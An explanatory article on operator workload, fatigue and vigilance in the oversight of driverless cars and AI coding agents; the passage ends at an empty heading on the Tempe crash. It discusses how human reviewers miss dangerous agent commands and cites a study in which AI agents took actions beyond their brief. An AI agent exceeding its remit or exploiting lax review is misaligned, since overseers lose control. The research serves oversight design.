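# Operator Workload, Fatigue and Cooldown in the Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems

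## What a supervising operator does and how the work is judged

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process and a person oversees the computer. The person sets the goal, monitors the work, answers the machine's requests and steps in when it fails. Power stations and aircraft have worked this way for decades, and driverless taxis and software agents that write code now do too. The person is called the operator, or the reviewer if the job is to approve or reject proposed actions. How well operators oversee depends partly on the number and spacing of the demands on them. One way to regulate these demands is a cooldown, a period after work in which the system sends the operator no requests, or only urgent ones.

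The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a supervisor who gives general directives to subordinates, who work out the details and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the subordinates' place. The operator works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening to bypass the automatic controller when necessary, and learning from the experience. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosis as a separate step before intervening, since an operator who notices that something is wrong must still work out what it is.

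One supervisor can serve many machines but, as Sheridan and Hennessy noted, cannot be aware of everything happening in the system at once. Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automation may increase the problems with human operators that designers hoped it would remove. The usual design leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

### Approving, answering and watching

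An intervention is any action the operator takes on the system, whether or not the system requested it. Oversight arrangements differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing. If a reviewer must approve each action beforehand, the work waits until they respond. Other systems send the operator a request only when their uncertainty is high. Engineers call this request an escalation, because it passes a decision up to the operator, and the system needs a fallback in case it goes unanswered, such as a queue, another operator or a safe stop. If the operator only watches and has the power to stop the system, inaction counts as approval, so an inattentive operator looks the same as a satisfied one.

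Real jobs mix these. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, remote staff suggest or approve driving choices that fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's staff answer requests but do not monitor, while Zoox's staff answer requests and also monitor the robotaxi fleet. Among programmers, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that people set limits in advance, follow the agent's work as it happens or review the result afterwards. It also found that trust, time pressure and the importance of the task affect how closely they look.

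Operators also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied millions of interactions with its products. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users have moved from approving the agent's steps towards watching it work. They approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reported, though The Decoder judged the rise in interruptions to be small.

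### A remote assistant and a code reviewer

Two jobs show how differently the same problem can appear. The first is remote assistance for a fleet of driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, which the dispatch software routes to a free assistant with the right certificate. The assistant replies, usually within seconds, and returns to a pool to wait for a question from another car. The questions range from whether a cabin is clean to which path leads around an obstacle. The assistant advises, and the car's software may reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, most questions resolve themselves before anyone answers.

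Some calls are far more demanding. After a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian, an assistant in Michigan phoned emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

If a vehicle gets no answer, it has to manage alone. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward J. Markey that its trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the senator's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and all seven declined to answer. Without that figure, a ratio of one assistant to 43 cars does not show how busy the assistant is.

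In the other job, a programmer reviews the actions of an AI coding agent. The programmer gives the agent a task, and it reads files, writes code and runs commands on the programmer's machine. At some steps it stops and prompts the programmer to approve or reject the action. Checking the finished code does not replace this review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

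The reviewer's job changed in August 2026, when Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. A reviewer in this mode sees far fewer prompts, and many of them concern actions the classifier has already blocked.

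The remote assistant works a shift with colleagues who can take the next question, whereas the programmer usually has nobody to hand over to, but can turn the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Workload, fatigue, sleepiness and alertness

Researchers have never settled on one definition of workload, as the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) acknowledged in its study of air traffic control, but most treat it as the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator can give. Task load, by contrast, is the demand itself, such as the number of aircraft in a sector. The same traffic can load two controllers differently, and controllers also adapt to it. A 1971 study by Sperandio found that they spent less time on each aircraft as traffic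 rose. Engineers often use utilisation, the fraction of time the operator is busy, as a stand-in for workload because it is easier to record, but it can mislead. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers reported that agents had lightened their workload, yet many still found supervising the agents mentally demanding.

Fatigue is a loss of capacity or willingness to continue a task. It builds up during demanding work or long, monotonous work, and rest relieves it. Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep, which depends on how long a person has been awake, how well they last slept and the time of day. Alertness is readiness to notice and respond at a given moment. Fatigue and sleepiness lower it, and boredom can lower it even in someone who slept well.

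A rested operator can still be overloaded, because rest does not reduce the number of things the operator has to track. In 1991, a controller at Los Angeles positioned a commuter aircraft on a runway, and a USAir 737 landing on the same runway hit it. Investigators listed high workload among the contributing causes.

Quiet shifts can also lead to errors, and an operator with almost nothing to do may still end a watch tired. When the Canadian Aviation Safety Board examined 217 air traffic control incidents in 1990, it attributed 60% of the system errors to lapses of planning, judgement or attention, and most of the operational errors happened when traffic was simple. These are counts, not rates, so part of the pattern may only reflect how many hours of simple traffic there are. Still, the National Research Council concluded that very low task load can cause boredom and reduce alertness, and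 so degrade performance as very high load can.

Employers' checks differ in how much of the shift they cover. May Mobility asks its remote staff before every shift whether they are well rested and sober. This may identify a sleepy employee before work begins, but it cannot predict how a burst of requests or five hours without any will affect that person later in the day. Waymo lets its assistants log out whenever they feel fatigued, which covers the whole shift but relies on people to notice their own decline.

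### Four measures of oversight quality

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review by Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), defines oversight as supervising, monitoring and intervening, which requires both enough knowledge to understand the system and enough power to change what it does. Four quantities show whether an operator with both is doing the job well.

Missed dangers are the share of dangerous events that the operator lets through. Needless interventions are the share of safe events that the operator stops or alters. Either figure means little alone, because an operator who stops everything misses no dangers but also stops every safe event. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on watchkeeping, separates how well a person can tell danger from safety (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person wants before acting (the response criterion). Expert air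 traffic controllers, for example, were more willing than trainees to order a correction when two aircraft seemed to be on conflicting courses. If missed dangers rise late in a shift, the operator could be worse at recognizing danger or could be waiting for more evidence, and these problems need different remedies.

Response time runs from when an operator is needed to when the operator's action takes effect, including any wait for a free operator. In remote assistance, the network accounts for little of this time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds, while the whole exchange takes seconds. Regaining an understanding of the situation can take much longer. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they could take control.

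The fourth measure is the quality of the action taken. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had recognised the ambiguity and a person had answered its request, but the answer was wrong. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, so the case is not evidence about workload or fatigue, but it weakens the companies' assurance that their software will reject unsafe advice.

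Waymo judges its assistants on "correctness and handling time". These criteria can conflict, because assistants can shorten handling time by looking less carefully.

### Why accidents and approvals are poor yardsticks

No crash followed the wrong answer in Austin, so a crash count would have missed it. An operator's error leads to an accident only when other things also go wrong, which makes accidents too rare to be a useful measure of oversight.

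If each answer from a remote assistant has a probability *p* of causing a crash, the chance of seeing no crash in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. In a hypothetical case, an employer that wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 100,000 causes a crash would therefore need about 300,000 answers without one. At an assumed rate of one answer a minute, an assistant would need 625 eight-hour shifts to supply them. Detecting that a longer shift doubles a crash rate of one in 100,000 would take more than two million answers under each schedule by the usual statistical standards, and the cars' software would have changed many times before the trial ended.

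Approvals, by contrast, are plentiful but carry little information. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, and most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. The approval rate also excludes every action for which the user has turned the prompt off.

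Self-reports are a better guide to how closely people review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Researchers can measure how often operators miss dangerous commands by planting some. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. That comparison doesn't count safe commands blocked by mistake, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also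 worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so programmers at work may well catch more. Even so, with a catch rate this low, it is hard to assume that an operator who approves a command has reviewed it.

Fatigue, habit or growing trust in the agent could each explain the decline over a session, so Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's brief.

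### The problem of load

An operator who gets too many requests tires and answers the later ones more slowly or carelessly. When requests are too few, attention drifts, especially as the automation becomes more reliable and gives people less reason to watch. A cooldown relieves an operator who has just worked hard, but it also adds idle time, and the requests it holds back must wait or be handled by someone or something else. When one of Waymo's 70 assistants logs out, the other 69 each take on about 1.4% more work. When a lone programmer stops answering, either the agent waits or a classifier decides instead.

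## How intervention load is counted

Intervention load is the demand that interventions place on an operator: how many there are, how long each lasts, how hard they are and how closely they follow one another. The simplest way to count it combines the number and the length into one figure, the share of time the operator is busy. For one operator serving *N* similar machines,

average utilisation = *N* × intervention time ÷ autonomous running time

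A machine that runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help adds about 3% to the operator's utilisation, so ten of them add 33%. Utilisation above 100% means requests arrive faster than the operator can clear them.

Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, used this formula to estimate how many robots one person could look after while the robots learn. Their robot arm practises a difficult job, such as fitting a disk over a rod, then undoes it to try again. If it fails to undo the job, the arm returns to its home position and waits for an operator to reset the scene. The team timed one robot on four jobs and multiplied the results by ten.

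| Job | Robot ran alone | Operator's time | Estimated utilisation with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |

The arm reset the scene by itself in 95% of cycles on the mouse job and only 80% on the disk job, yet the mouse job took more than twice as much of the operator's time. Counting failures instead of time would have ranked the disk job as the heavier load.

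Nobody ran ten robots at once, so the estimate assumes that all ten would run and fail as the first one did. Qiao and colleagues say that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". Even at 30.8%, two robots will sometimes need help at once. In a simple queue model, this happens about 8% of the time if failures are random and independent. The team proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that is waiting, but it has not tested either idea.

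For Waymo, the ratio of cars to assistants is public but the request rate is not, so we can only calculate the request rate that a given workload would imply. Suppose answering a request takes 20 seconds. An assistant with 43 cars would then be busy half the time if each car sent a request every 29 minutes, and all the time if each sent one every 14 minutes.

### Fan-out

In human-robot interaction research, fan-out is the largest number of machines one person can serve. Researchers calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up.

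fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a machine runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator can help ten others before the first needs help again, so the fan-out is 11.

Full fan-out is an upper limit that no real operator could sustain, because the operator must be busy 100% of the time and the machines must need help strictly in turn. For the robot arms, the formula gives 33 robots for the test tube job and 118 for the disk job, but only if no two robots ever fail at the same time.

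Interaction time also tends to grow with the fleet, because an operator who returns to a machine has to work out what has happened since the last visit. If each one-minute intervention in the example took an additional 27 seconds for recovery, as is often seen in automated vehicles, the fan-out would fall from 11 to just under 8.

Neglect time, like interaction time, varies. It shortens in heavy traffic, and after a hasty repair the machine may need help again sooner with the same problem. It also depends on what counts as acceptable performance, so a company that tolerates longer stoppages can report a higher fan-out with the same machines and staff.

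Another objection is that the formula leaves out the work of finding the machine that needs help. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on connected robots, describes software that does this for the operator. Fleet-DAgger directs people to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks, but it ignores network delays and assumes that supervisors can switch between robots immediately. The survey cites evidence that supervising more robots raises operators' workload and can reduce their awareness of the situation, but it found that researchers have largely not measured how workload grows with the size of the fleet.

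Published estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement to studies that mixed watching with intervening, because interventions differ so much in length and complexity.

### Waiting for a busy operator

Requests that arrive while the operator is busy have to wait, and the wait grows much faster than utilisation. In the simplest queue model, one operator takes requests in order of arrival. The requests come at random at a steady average rate, and the time each one takes also varies at random (in an exponential distribution). If *u* is utilisation, a new request finds on average *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) requests ahead of it, counting the one in progress. Each of those takes the mean handling time, so

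mean wait = mean handling time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

With a mean handling time of 3 minutes, the mean wait is 3 minutes at 50% utilisation, 12 minutes at 80% and 27 minutes at 90%. Moving from 80% to 90% increases the work by an eighth but more than doubles the wait, because it halves the operator's spare time for clearing a backlog.

Waits also depend on how much the length of requests varies. If every request took exactly 3 minutes, the waits would be half as long. If 95% of requests took one minute and the other 5% took 41 minutes, the mean request time would still be 3 minutes and utilisation could still be 50%, but the mean wait would rise from 3 minutes to about 14. Remote assistance may be closer to the second case, since most questions take seconds but an occasional collision can occupy an assistant for much longer.

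Requests wait far less when operators share a queue than when each operator has their own. The table gives the mean wait when each operator is equally busy, so ten operators handle ten times as many requests as one.

| Utilisation of each operator | One operator | Two sharing a queue | Ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 min | 1 min | 1 s |
| 80% | 12 min | 5 min | 37 s |
| 90% | 27 min | 13 min | 2 min |

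A large pool like Waymo's can therefore keep its assistants quite busy without long waits if the requests are independent. A programmer who reviews several coding agents alone is in the first column. The model overstates the wait for a small fleet because a machine that has stopped to wait for an answer sends no new requests.

Delay matters more for some requests than for others. At a US road dispatch centre, staff can put off paperwork for a whole shift in an emergency, but a message on an overhead road sign can wait 7 minutes at most.

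### A dispatch centre with driverless vehicles

That deadline comes from *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020), which presents a fuller model of a regional centre that watches over state roads. The researchers interviewed transport staff, including some from the North Carolina Turnpike Authority, and listed the dispatchers' tasks with the frequency, duration and priority of each. They then simulated an eight-hour shift 2,000 times. Working dispatchers checked the results, and the team adjusted the model until the dispatchers felt it matched their job.

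A single dispatcher was busy about 76% of the time on an ordinary shift. The team then added work that driverless vehicles might create, which was four or five interactions a day with individual vehicles and three brief checks an hour on platoons (convoys of automated trucks). This raised the figure to about 82%. The team also tripled the frequency and length of the new tasks to represent overcautious vehicles that cause more traffic conflicts. The dispatcher was then busy 93% of the time, and 97% in an emergency such as a hurricane evacuation.

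Adding a second dispatcher to share all the tasks reduced the time each was busy from 82% to about 54%. It did not halve to 41% because the two also had to decide who would do what. Giving all the driverless-vehicle work to a specialist avoided this extra work but left the original dispatcher busy 76% of the time and the specialist 15%. Cummings and colleagues preferred sharing because they took sustained utilisation above 70% as a sign of overwork and below 30% as a risk of boredom and distraction.

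The figures for existing work are more reliable than those for driverless vehicles. No public data existed on how often or for how long these vehicles would need a dispatcher, so the team used guesses it considered conservative. It advised other centres to build their own models.

### Switching, difficulty and bunching

An operator who handles thirty one-minute requests from thirty different cars in an hour has the same utilisation, 50%, as one who handles a single half-hour case. But the first operator has to understand thirty different situations. If each took the 27 seconds mentioned above to understand, that operator would be busy for about 73% of the hour. A question about whether a cabin is clean takes much less time to understand, and the situation of a car stuck among emergency vehicles may take longer. An employer that starts the clock when the operator opens a request will include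 this time in the handling time, but one that estimates handling time from practice on a single machine will miss it.

Handling time is a poor guide to difficulty. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was only one word. A log of handling times would make a careless answer look like lighter work than a careful one. Unlike handling time, questionnaires and physiological sensors can give some indication of mental effort.

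The period an employer averages over also matters. An operator who is fully occupied for three hours and almost idle for the other five averages about 40% over the shift, the same as one who is occupied for about 40% of every hour. But the first will have long queues during the three busy hours. A running average that gives recent minutes more weight would distinguish the two.

### The load of watching

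The calculations so far treat an operator who is not intervening as free. That assumption suits Waymo's assistants, but Zoox's staff also monitor the fleet, so they can be working hard even when they are not intervening.

Bogg and Birrell studied this part of the job separately. They asked 24 people to watch simulated driverless cars on a 50-inch screen, with a video feed for each car. Every participant watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars, for 15 minutes each. The cars often stopped, usually for ordinary reasons such as traffic lights, and the participants had to spot the ones that were stuck. They handed those cars to an imaginary colleague instead of solving the problem themselves. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop designed to tempt the participant to act, for instance by staying put after the light had turned green.

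Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage, misjudging which cars needed help and handing over some that did not. In a real control room, each needless handover would add to a colleague's intervention load.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that people could cope with temporary surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance. But the press release for the same study, Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. With only 24 participants, a real decline could fail to reach statistical significance, so the study does not show that nine is safe. Its trials also lasted only 15 minutes, so they cannot show how many cars a person could watch for a whole shift.

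The release also gives a mean response time of 13 seconds, which allows a rough check on the utilisation formula. If each car makes one tempting stop every ten minutes, nine cars produce 0.9 such stops a minute. At 13 seconds each, these would occupy the participant for about 20% of the time, compared with about 11% for five cars and less than 7% for three. By this count, even participants overseeing nine cars should have had little to do. If performance did fall at nine, the formula left out most of the load, which came from checking the cars that turned out to be fine.

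The display can change the number of interventions without any change in the fleet. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied an amber border that normally appeared around a car's video once the car had been still for ten seconds. When they left the border out for some stops, people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to miss more of the stuck cars. They think the border had reassured people that the car had detected its delay.

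Participants also intervened more often when stops were longer, with a correlation of 0.83 between stop length and the chance of intervention. Over half of the needless interventions involved cars picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops averaged 45 seconds, and participants could not see the passengers' progress. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car sent a clear message asking for help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not ask. An employer may therefore be able to reduce load by showing operators why a car has stopped, without changing how many cars each person watches.

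### The San Francisco power outage

Sharing a queue works well when cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco caused the same problem for much of Waymo's fleet at once. The failure affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos on social media showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

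A few days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". A backlog built up, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

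Waymo's admission that its staff fell behind is good evidence that they did, because the company had an interest in blaming the outage. Waymo named the scale of the power failure and the number of dead traffic lights as the main causes of the gridlock. The company did not say how many requests the cars sent, how many assistants were on duty or how long the cars waited, so nobody outside it can work out how far behind the assistants fell or what their utilisation was that day.

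Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose one assistant handles 43 cars and needs 20 seconds for each answer. If each car sends a question every 30 minutes, the assistant is busy about 48% of the time. If the traffic lights then fail and each car needs a confirmation after every five minutes of driving, the formula gives 287%. The assistant can answer only three cars a minute, so each car waits about nine minutes for every five minutes it drives. Assistants with cars in other cities could take some of the excess, but a pool large enough for an ordinary day can still be far too small for a failure like this.

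Delays can also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free particular cars before others could move, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate case. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they could spend time on a car that is still blocked.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. After December it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This lowers the load on staff but removes a human check from some of those crossings, and Waymo gave no figures on how often the check had caught a mistake.

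Waymo cars came to a standstill in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, but the published facts do not establish this as a second case of overloaded staff. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of cars became stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park, after the fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and the station reported no injuries. Waymo was not the only cause of the jam. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, listed the large number of cars among several factors. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, accused it in a letter of causing key obstructions.

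ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) described a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for stricter rules and cited reports that "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". If those reports are right, people at the scene had trouble taking control of the cars, which is a different failure from a long queue at a remote centre. In its statement to the station, Waymo cited its record at big events and the lessons it was working through with officials, but did not mention a backlog. City transit officials later restricted autonomous vehicles during Fleet Week, an annual naval celebration. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that they based the restrictions on lessons from July 4.

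## How fatigue and boredom weaken supervision

Operators can miss things even when their queue is empty. People who watch for rare signals usually detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Psychologists have studied it for eighty years and still disagree about whether watching exhausts people or bores them. Whether operators need less to do or more depends on the answer.

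### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to do well, yet they missed more and more signals as a patrol went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps against a plain white background, and occasionally it made a double jump. Observers watched for two hours and reported the double jumps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

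Later experiments with many other tasks showed the same pattern. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it could begin within the first few minutes. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that an individual's performance rarely declines so smoothly.

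Observers also do worse when events come faster, even if the proportion that are signals stays the same. A programmer whose agent sends prompts twice as often may therefore catch a smaller share of the dangerous commands. Signals are harder to catch when they are brief, come at irregular times or appear in unpredictable places.

In many experiments, false alarms fell along with detections. The observers' sensitivity held steady, but their response criterion rose, so they wanted more evidence before reporting a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Sensitivity fell mainly when signals were hard to distinguish, events came quickly or the task relied on memory. In the more recent work that Hemmerich and colleagues review, a stricter criterion and momentary lapses of attention predict the vigilance decrement more reliably than lost sensitivity.

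### Too much effort or too little to do

According to the overload theory, concentrating on a display where almost nothing happens uses up the observer's limited mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. In support, researchers have found that performance declines more steeply in more demanding tasks and after sleep deprivation. The theory implies that an employer should make the signals easier to see, shorten the watch or let people rest.

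According to the underload theory, a monotonous task bores observers, so their attention drifts to other thoughts and they carry on mechanically. People do report more wandering thoughts as a task continues, and some perform better when the task is more varied or when they have a second task. An employer who accepts this theory would add work or variety, but according to the overload theory, that should make performance worse.

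Experiments on complex displays have produced mixed results on whether performance declines over time. When Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people monitor six to 36 sources and found little or no decline even over several hours, though the observers missed signals throughout.

Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that no single theory yet explains all the results. Several newer accounts combine the two. In one, mental resources stay constant but the mind wanders by default, and people gradually lose the control they need to keep it on the task. In another, people constantly weigh the value of continuing against that of other things they could be doing, often without realising it. This would explain why motivation matters, although rewards have improved performance only briefly. One experiment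 found that performance declined markedly over time under both low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though later studies have not always replicated this.

The overload theory also has a definition problem. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) notes that after decades of research nobody has defined "cognitive resources" objectively. Without an independent measure of these resources, a researcher can explain almost any decline as depletion.

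Hancock goes further, arguing that experimenters create the vigilance decrement themselves by forcing people to do a dull task they did not choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that the decrement also appears in realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance.

### Active fatigue, passive fatigue and lack of sleep

In 2001 Desmond and Hancock distinguished two kinds of fatigue that a task can produce. Active fatigue comes from sustained demanding work, such as driving in gusty wind. Passive fatigue is the loss of alertness that comes from monitoring with little to do. Both make people tired and less engaged, but active fatigue also tends to cause distress.

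Chong and Baldwin describe a view that matches active fatigue with the overload theory and passive fatigue with the underload theory. If this view is right, both theories could be right, because they describe different states that one operator could experience in a single shift. A Waymo assistant could develop active fatigue while clearing a backlog after a power failure, then passive fatigue during a quiet night.

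The Dutch road safety institute SWOV explains in *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?* that drivers develop passive fatigue from having too little to do rather than too little to see. Adding video feeds may therefore do little to prevent passive fatigue in an operator who seldom has to act.

Lack of sleep and time of day are separate causes of lost alertness. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) calls fatigue from poor sleep "internal" and distinguishes it from fatigue from the task. Either can occur alone, and their effects add up when both are present.

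Favaro and colleagues at Waymo also report that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy or shows signs of sleepiness. Assistants who log out when they feel fatigued may therefore do so too late.

### Simulators and a test track

In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues used wind gusts in a driving simulator to produce active fatigue and full automation to produce passive fatigue, alongside a control condition. At the end of each drive, a van pulled out in front of the car. Matthews reports in slides summarising the work, *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, that drivers were slowest to brake and steer after the automated drive. Some of the delay may have come from having to resume driving rather than from fatigue.

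Matthews also describes experiments in which replying to text messages during automated driving made drivers quicker to respond to a later emergency, as the underload theory would predict. Texting during ordinary driving slowed later responses. Replying to voice messages kept drivers more engaged but did not make them respond faster, so an operator can feel more involved without becoming more alert. Texting also caused distress, and Matthews doubts that it is a practical remedy.

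Giving people control over the automation did not solve the problem either. In another simulator study, drivers could switch on full automation for five minutes at a time. The 44 who used it became more distressed over the drive than the 49 who did not. The drivers chose whether to use it, so other differences between the groups could explain part of this result, but the study does not support the idea that operators will use automation to manage their own fatigue.

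Fatigued operators sometimes rely too little on automation rather than too much. Matthews reports a two-hour simulation in which people supervised several drones while software recommended answers to a surveillance task. The recommendations helped when the task was difficult, yet people followed them less as the session went on. They may have been trying to reduce how much they had to consider.

Most such studies take place in simulators, where emergencies are far more common than on the road. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, used a real car, a Volkswagen Golf prototype, on a test track in Stuttgart. Their 23 participants had no experience of automated vehicles. Each took three rides of 17 minutes, in varying order:

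- In the manual ride, the participant drove.
- In the Level 2 ride, the car drove and the participant had to supervise it constantly and step in if it failed.
- In the Level 3 ride, the car drove and the participant only had to take over if it asked, which it would do in advance.

After each ride, participants rated their workload and sleepiness. An electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. At the front of the head, the team measured activity in the alpha frequency band, which tends to increase with fatigue, and in the theta band, which tends to increase with mental effort.

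Participants rated their workload lowest in the Level 3 ride, 11 points below Level 2 and 14 points below manual driving. They were also sleepier than in the manual ride, by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, with more alpha and less theta activity. The paper's abstract says participants were sleepier in Level 3 than in either other ride, but only the difference from manual driving was statistically significant.

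The Level 3 ride resembles a remote assistant's wait for the next question, and the Level 2 ride resembles constant monitoring. Figalová and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between Level 2 and manual driving, so constant supervision was not an easy job even though the car did the driving. They did not test how well participants could take over, so the experiment does not show that the sleepier ones would have done it worse. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* found that drivers' performance on a detection task began to fall at 40 minutes, more than twice the length of the rides in Stuttgart.

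### Waymo's early tests

In 2012 and 2013, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, lent experimental cars to Google employees who had not worked on the system. The cars could keep to their lane on freeways, but the driver had to watch constantly and be ready to take over. Each employee received two hours of training on the system's abilities and limits, and knew that a camera was recording inside the car.

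Favaro and colleagues report that the footage showed drivers using personal devices and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps (involuntary lapses into sleep lasting a few seconds), and some slept at the wheel for longer. By the end of the programme, every participant had clearly been inattentive at times.

Drivers behaved carelessly in 66% of sessions over 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes. A longer session gives a driver more time to do something careless, but if the rate had been constant, the long sessions would have had to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce this gap. Unless they did, drivers became more careless as the session went on. People who took longer drives may also have differed in other ways, such as driving home tired after work.

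The effect appeared within two weeks of regular use, so some of it probably came from growing trust. Favaro and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to overreliance on a system that the company had described as experimental. They also note that drowsy drivers often look for something else to do to stay alert, so boredom may have contributed too. In that case, using the phone is a response to passive fatigue and also a new source of inattention.

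Waymo cites these tests as one reason it turned to cars that do not need a human driver. The company therefore had an interest in showing that people supervise badly, but the employees fell asleep even though they knew about the camera.

### The Tempe crash

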